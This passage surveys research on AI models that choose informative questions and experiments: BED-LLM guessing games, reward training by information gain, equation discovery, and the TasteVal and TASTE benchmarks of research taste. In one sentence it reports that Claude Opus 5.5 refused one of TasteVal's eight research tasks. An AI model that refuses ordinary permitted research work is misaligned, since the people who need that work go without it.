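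1. The program prompts the language model for a varied batch of candidates that fit the answers so far.
2. It checks each candidate against every earlier question. If the model gives the answer actually received a very low probability for that candidate, the program discards it. The survivors get equal probabilities.
3. It prompts the model for questions that would split the survivors roughly in half.
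4. For each question and each survivor, it reads off the model's probability of a "yes", and from these it calculates the expected information gain (EIG).
5. It asks the question with the highest EIG and keeps the survivors that fit the new answer.

The fourth step uses the second form of the EIG, the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that would remain if the hidden item were known. In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, the hidden item is a man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is he European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and 0.17 would remain if we knew who he was, so the question's EIG is 0.80 bits. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain, so that question's EIG is 0.01 bits.

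Six language models were tested on 100 hidden items in each category, with a separate copy of the model giving the answers. The table shows the average success rate across the six models.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks directly | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Model picks from the same candidate questions | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 75% | 52% | 40% |
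| EIG without the hypothesis filter | 33% | 29% | 18% |
| EIG without its second term | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| Full method | 86% | 74% | 52% |

Without the filter, the formula did no better than letting the model ask directly. Candidates generated from a list of past answers often contradicted those answers, and contradictions became more common as the list grew, so the formula often chose questions that split the wrong set of animals.

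The method's performance also depends on which probabilities the language model supplies. The first form of the EIG needs a probability for every possible animal after each possible answer, and a version that used this form averaged 42% over all three categories, against 71% for the full method. The model's estimate of how likely one animal, such as a horse, is to get a "yes" to a question is evidently more reliable than its probability distribution over all animals.

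In a second test, the program had five multiple-choice questions to learn a person's taste in films before recommending ten. The gain over asking directly was smaller than in the first test, and it was clearest when one kind of model asked the questions and a different kind simulated the person. Using the score without its second term brought no improvement.

Scientific evidence is harder to weigh than the answers in a guessing game. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built 96,000 test cases from published biology for *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* Each case gives a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a certain cell line, and up to 16 related findings. The model must state the probability that the hypothesis holds. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol rated a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three times in four.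 But the average squared error of their probabilities was no lower than 0.25, the error from always answering 50%.

Igoe and colleagues then trained a much smaller open model with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, and one version reduced the error to 0.177. When they chose experiments by EIG using the trained model's probabilities, each experiment gave about 2.5 times as much information as one chosen by a prompted frontier model. In a field left out of the training data, the probabilities stayed roughly the right size, but the model lost much of its ability to tell good hypotheses from bad ones.

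### Training with information as the reward

BED-LLM needs many calls to the language model at every turn. Deep Adaptive Design avoided similarly heavy computation at each step by training a policy in advance, and two groups have done the same with language models.

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained models on Twenty Questions with 1,000 items from 20 categories. At a given point in a game, the model generates eight continuations of up to three questions each, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has two parts. One is the EIG of the first question, at most 1 bit, calculated much as in BED-LLM. The other gives 5 points for a correct guess and subtracts 1 for every other question. Early on, the models rarely guessed, so Hartmann and colleagues left out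 the EIG for the first half of training.

The model being trained supplied both the hypotheses and the likelihoods for its own reward, while a larger frozen model gave the answers. On animals and plants, categories left out of training, the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models beat a reimplementation of BED-LLM in two of the four comparisons and were 25 to 36 times faster. In one of the four, BED-LLM did worse than the untrained 14-billion-parameter model. Choudhury and colleagues saw no such drop, so the reimplementation or the smaller model may be the cause.

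Kriz and colleagues take the reward out of the trained model's hands. They fix a list of hypotheses, give them equal prior probabilities, and have a separate, larger language model supply the likelihood of each answer under each hypothesis. For a question $x$ after the history $h$, the reward is

$$r = \sum_{\ell} p(\theta_\ell \mid h) \sum_{y} p(y \mid \theta_\ell, x)\, \log \frac{p(y \mid \theta_\ell, x)}{p(y \mid h, x)}$$

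where $\theta_\ell$ is a hypothesis on the list and $y$ a possible answer. This is exactly the EIG for the list. Blau and colleagues' stepwise reward used only the answer that a simulated episode happened to produce. Suppose eight animals are equally likely. Asking "Is it a horse?" gives 3 bits of information if it is and 0.19 if it isn't, an average of 0.54, whereas a question that splits the animals evenly always gives 1 bit. With a realised reward, a lucky guess would look three times as good as the better question. Kriz and colleagues found that models learned better from the expected reward.

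| Method | Source of hypotheses | Source of likelihoods | When the EIG is calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | Language model, filtered | The same model | During the game |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Model in training, filtered | The same model | During training |
| Kriz and colleagues | Fixed list | Separate, larger model | During training |

Separating the two roles lets training include hypotheses the untrained model would seldom generate. The larger model's likelihoods can also be stored and reused, and that model isn't needed after training. But the reward measures information only about hypotheses on the list. Kriz and colleagues also reward the reasoning that the model writes before each question, and can add the rewards from several later questions. Adding later rewards helped in problems where the benefit of a good first question comes only later. Their trained models gathered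 more information than BED-LLM-style methods and earlier training methods, with much less computation, including in new categories.

Both groups then tested their models on MediQ, a simulated consultation in which the model questions a patient before it answers a multiple-choice question about the case. Neither group had trained its models on medical dialogue. Kriz and colleagues report an improvement. In Hartmann and colleagues' test, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at 54%, and its share of wrong commitments rose from 20.7% to 22.2%. These changes are small, so the evidence that skill at a guessing game carries over to medicine is weak.

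### Equations from a language model, weights from a numerical engine

A hypothesis in science is often an equation with unknown constants, and here a computer can do the weighing exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, use a language model only to propose equations. A numerical engine fits each equation's constants to the data and calculates its evidence,

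$$Z_m = \int p(\text{data} \mid \theta_m, m)\, p(\theta_m \mid m)\, d\theta_m$$

which is the probability of the data under equation $m$, averaged over the prior for its constants $\theta_m$. An equation's weight is its evidence divided by the total for all equations in the pool. Flexible equations get no automatic advantage, because an equation that could fit almost anything gives a low probability to any particular set of data.

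The next experiment is the one with the highest joint EIG, which splits into two parts:

$$I(y;\, m, \theta_m) = I(y;\, m) + I(y;\, \theta_m \mid m)$$

The first part is information about which equation is right, and the second is about the constants within each equation. Yuh and colleagues give the example of a drug that slows an enzyme. It may compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or attach somewhere else. Suppose the drug doubles the relevant term in either standard equation. When the molecule is scarce, at a tenth of the concentration that gives half the maximum rate without the drug, the two equations predict rates of 4.8% and 4.5% of the maximum. When there is a thousand times as much of it, they predict 98% and 50%, because the molecule crowds out a competing drug but not one that attaches elsewhere. An experiment at high concentration would therefore show which equation is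 right.

After each outcome, the engine refits the pool of equations and sends the language model the weights, the fitted constants, and the pattern of errors each equation leaves. If a straight line's errors curve systematically, the language model can propose a nonlinear equation, so the pool can gain the right equation even if it started without it.

Yuh and colleagues tested the method on four simulated benchmarks:

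| Benchmark | What the method has to discover |
|---|---|
| ChemBench | Rates of enzyme reactions |
| BoxingGym | Ecological and statistical processes |
| ForceBench | Laws of force and motion |
| NewtonBench | Altered versions of physical laws |

Yuh and colleagues' method had the lowest final prediction error on all four benchmarks and recovered the exact form of the equation more often than its rivals. The rivals included Claude Opus 5.5 predicting directly from the data, and an agent that fits proposed equations by regression and picks experiments on which the equations disagree. Every method used Claude Opus 5.5. On every benchmark except ForceBench, the researchers removed the variable names and task descriptions so that the language model could not just recall a textbook formula.

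The method's error was lowest when the language model received both kinds of feedback and highest when it received neither. Scoring experiments by the joint EIG also beat scoring them by information about the equation alone or its constants alone. Yuh and colleagues' comparison favours explicit equations in one respect, since every system in these benchmarks follows a law that someone wrote down. An earlier study with BoxingGym found no consistent benefit from adding a statistical model to a language model, so how the two are connected probably matters a good deal.

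### Experimental taste in GPU-hours

In AI research, an experiment is usually a training run, and a language model that chooses one describes it in words for someone else to carry out. If the description is vague, whoever carries it out makes the missing choices. In *Designing Informative Actions*, Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this on 30 invented problems, in which the task was to work out which of six components had improved a neural network. Each experiment removed some components and repeated the training a chosen number of times. The score was the information gained per unit of cost, as a percentage of the best possible within the budget. Two language models each scored 13% when the prompt asked only for the name of an action, and 76% and 57% when it asked for a complete design. The low score is mostly due to the fixed rule that filled in the missing choices,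 since both models got exactly the same result.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compare language models with human researchers on real training runs. They measure what they call experimental taste, the skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them when the problem is given. The eight tasks include choosing data for pretraining, training language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no solutions end up in training data.

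Each run uses two agents to separate taste from programming skill. The Researcher, the model or person under test, describes an experiment. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports back, without knowing whether the Researcher is human. The Researcher sees scores on validation data, but the final result comes from test data it never sees. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100 graphics processor or 120 hours of elapsed time.

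Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, works like the acceleration factor for self-driving laboratories, with GPU-hours in place of experiments. It divides the hours the expert took to reach a given score by the hours the model took. Two runs seldom end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score, counting the weaker run's whole budget and the hours the stronger run took to first reach that score. With a 40-hour budget, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2 if the model reached the expert's final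 score after 20 hours, and 10/40 = 0.25 if the expert reached the model's final score after 10 hours. A model's overall figure is the geometric mean over its six runs on each task and then over the tasks, so multipliers of 4 and 0.25 on two tasks average out to 1.

This method may fail to distinguish between weak models, whose runs may all finish below the expert's first submission and so get the same multiplier. It also gives a model no credit for how far it exceeds the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in time (GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 or the expert baseline) and multiply the ratios between references to express every result relative to the expert.

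Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because multipliers can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and its multiplier on the other seven was 2.25. The comparison, if anything, favours the humans, because it sets the model's average over runs against the best of two or more human attempts on each task.

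Among the leading models, the compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). A second measure is the model's final score divided by the expert's, regardless of how much compute the run used, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores zero. It has doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change in pace.

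Part of the difference comes from how the two measures work. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the hours double, from 0.7 after 5 hours to 1.0 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead finishes at 1.1, but it reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier is 2. A model that is always 0.3 ahead finishes at 1.3 and has a multiplier of 8. When returns diminish like this, steady gains in score become exponential gains in the multiplier. This alone can't explain why one trend bent in December 2025 and the other didn't. The multiplier may still be more useful for forecasting AI progress, since computing power often limits research.

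The transcripts show where the experts were still better. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model solutions and found that all of them, like the human solutions, used only components that already existed in the literature.

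They also tested how well models can predict an experiment's outcome. On 1,173 past experiments, the best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the score would stay the same and the smallest error that random variation allows.

Jaffe and Sherburn list several reasons why the multiplier may overstate taste in frontier research. In their tasks, scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes and gives a clear, low-noise answer, and every task fits on one processor. Real projects often lack such a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the scores, so a fair comparison would look better for the models.

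Other limits may have led the study to understate what the models can do. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert, so a model with an equal budget might do considerably better. When the program required Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while its experiments ran, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval included no gain. In that setup, it often wrote down its predictions in advance, along with conditions for abandoning the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to tune the agents, and a better Coder might also help. Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder seems to make little difference, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 with the split and 0.80 when it did both jobs.

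### Agreement with researchers

TasteVal assigns participants their problems, so it doesn't test the choice of what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark for AI safety research, comes closer. A language model wrote research proposals, and AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence and where the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. A model's result is the share of these pairs in which it prefers the same proposal as the researchers.

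Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of the 50% expected from chance, and with so few pairs each figure is uncertain by about 10 points. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that answered different research questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how directly each one answered it.

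The two benchmarks can rank the same researcher differently. TasteVal scores an idea by running the experiment and measuring the result, so a strange idea that works earns a high score. TASTE runs no experiments, and a model that disagrees with the researchers counts as wrong even if its preferred proposal would have turned out better. TASTE also excludes pairs on which experienced people disagree, which may be the ones where good judgement matters most. However, it can cover work that has no score to optimise, such as forecasting the risks of future AI systems. Checking whether the researchers or Fable 5 had chosen better would require carrying out both proposals in a pair, and some answers might take years.
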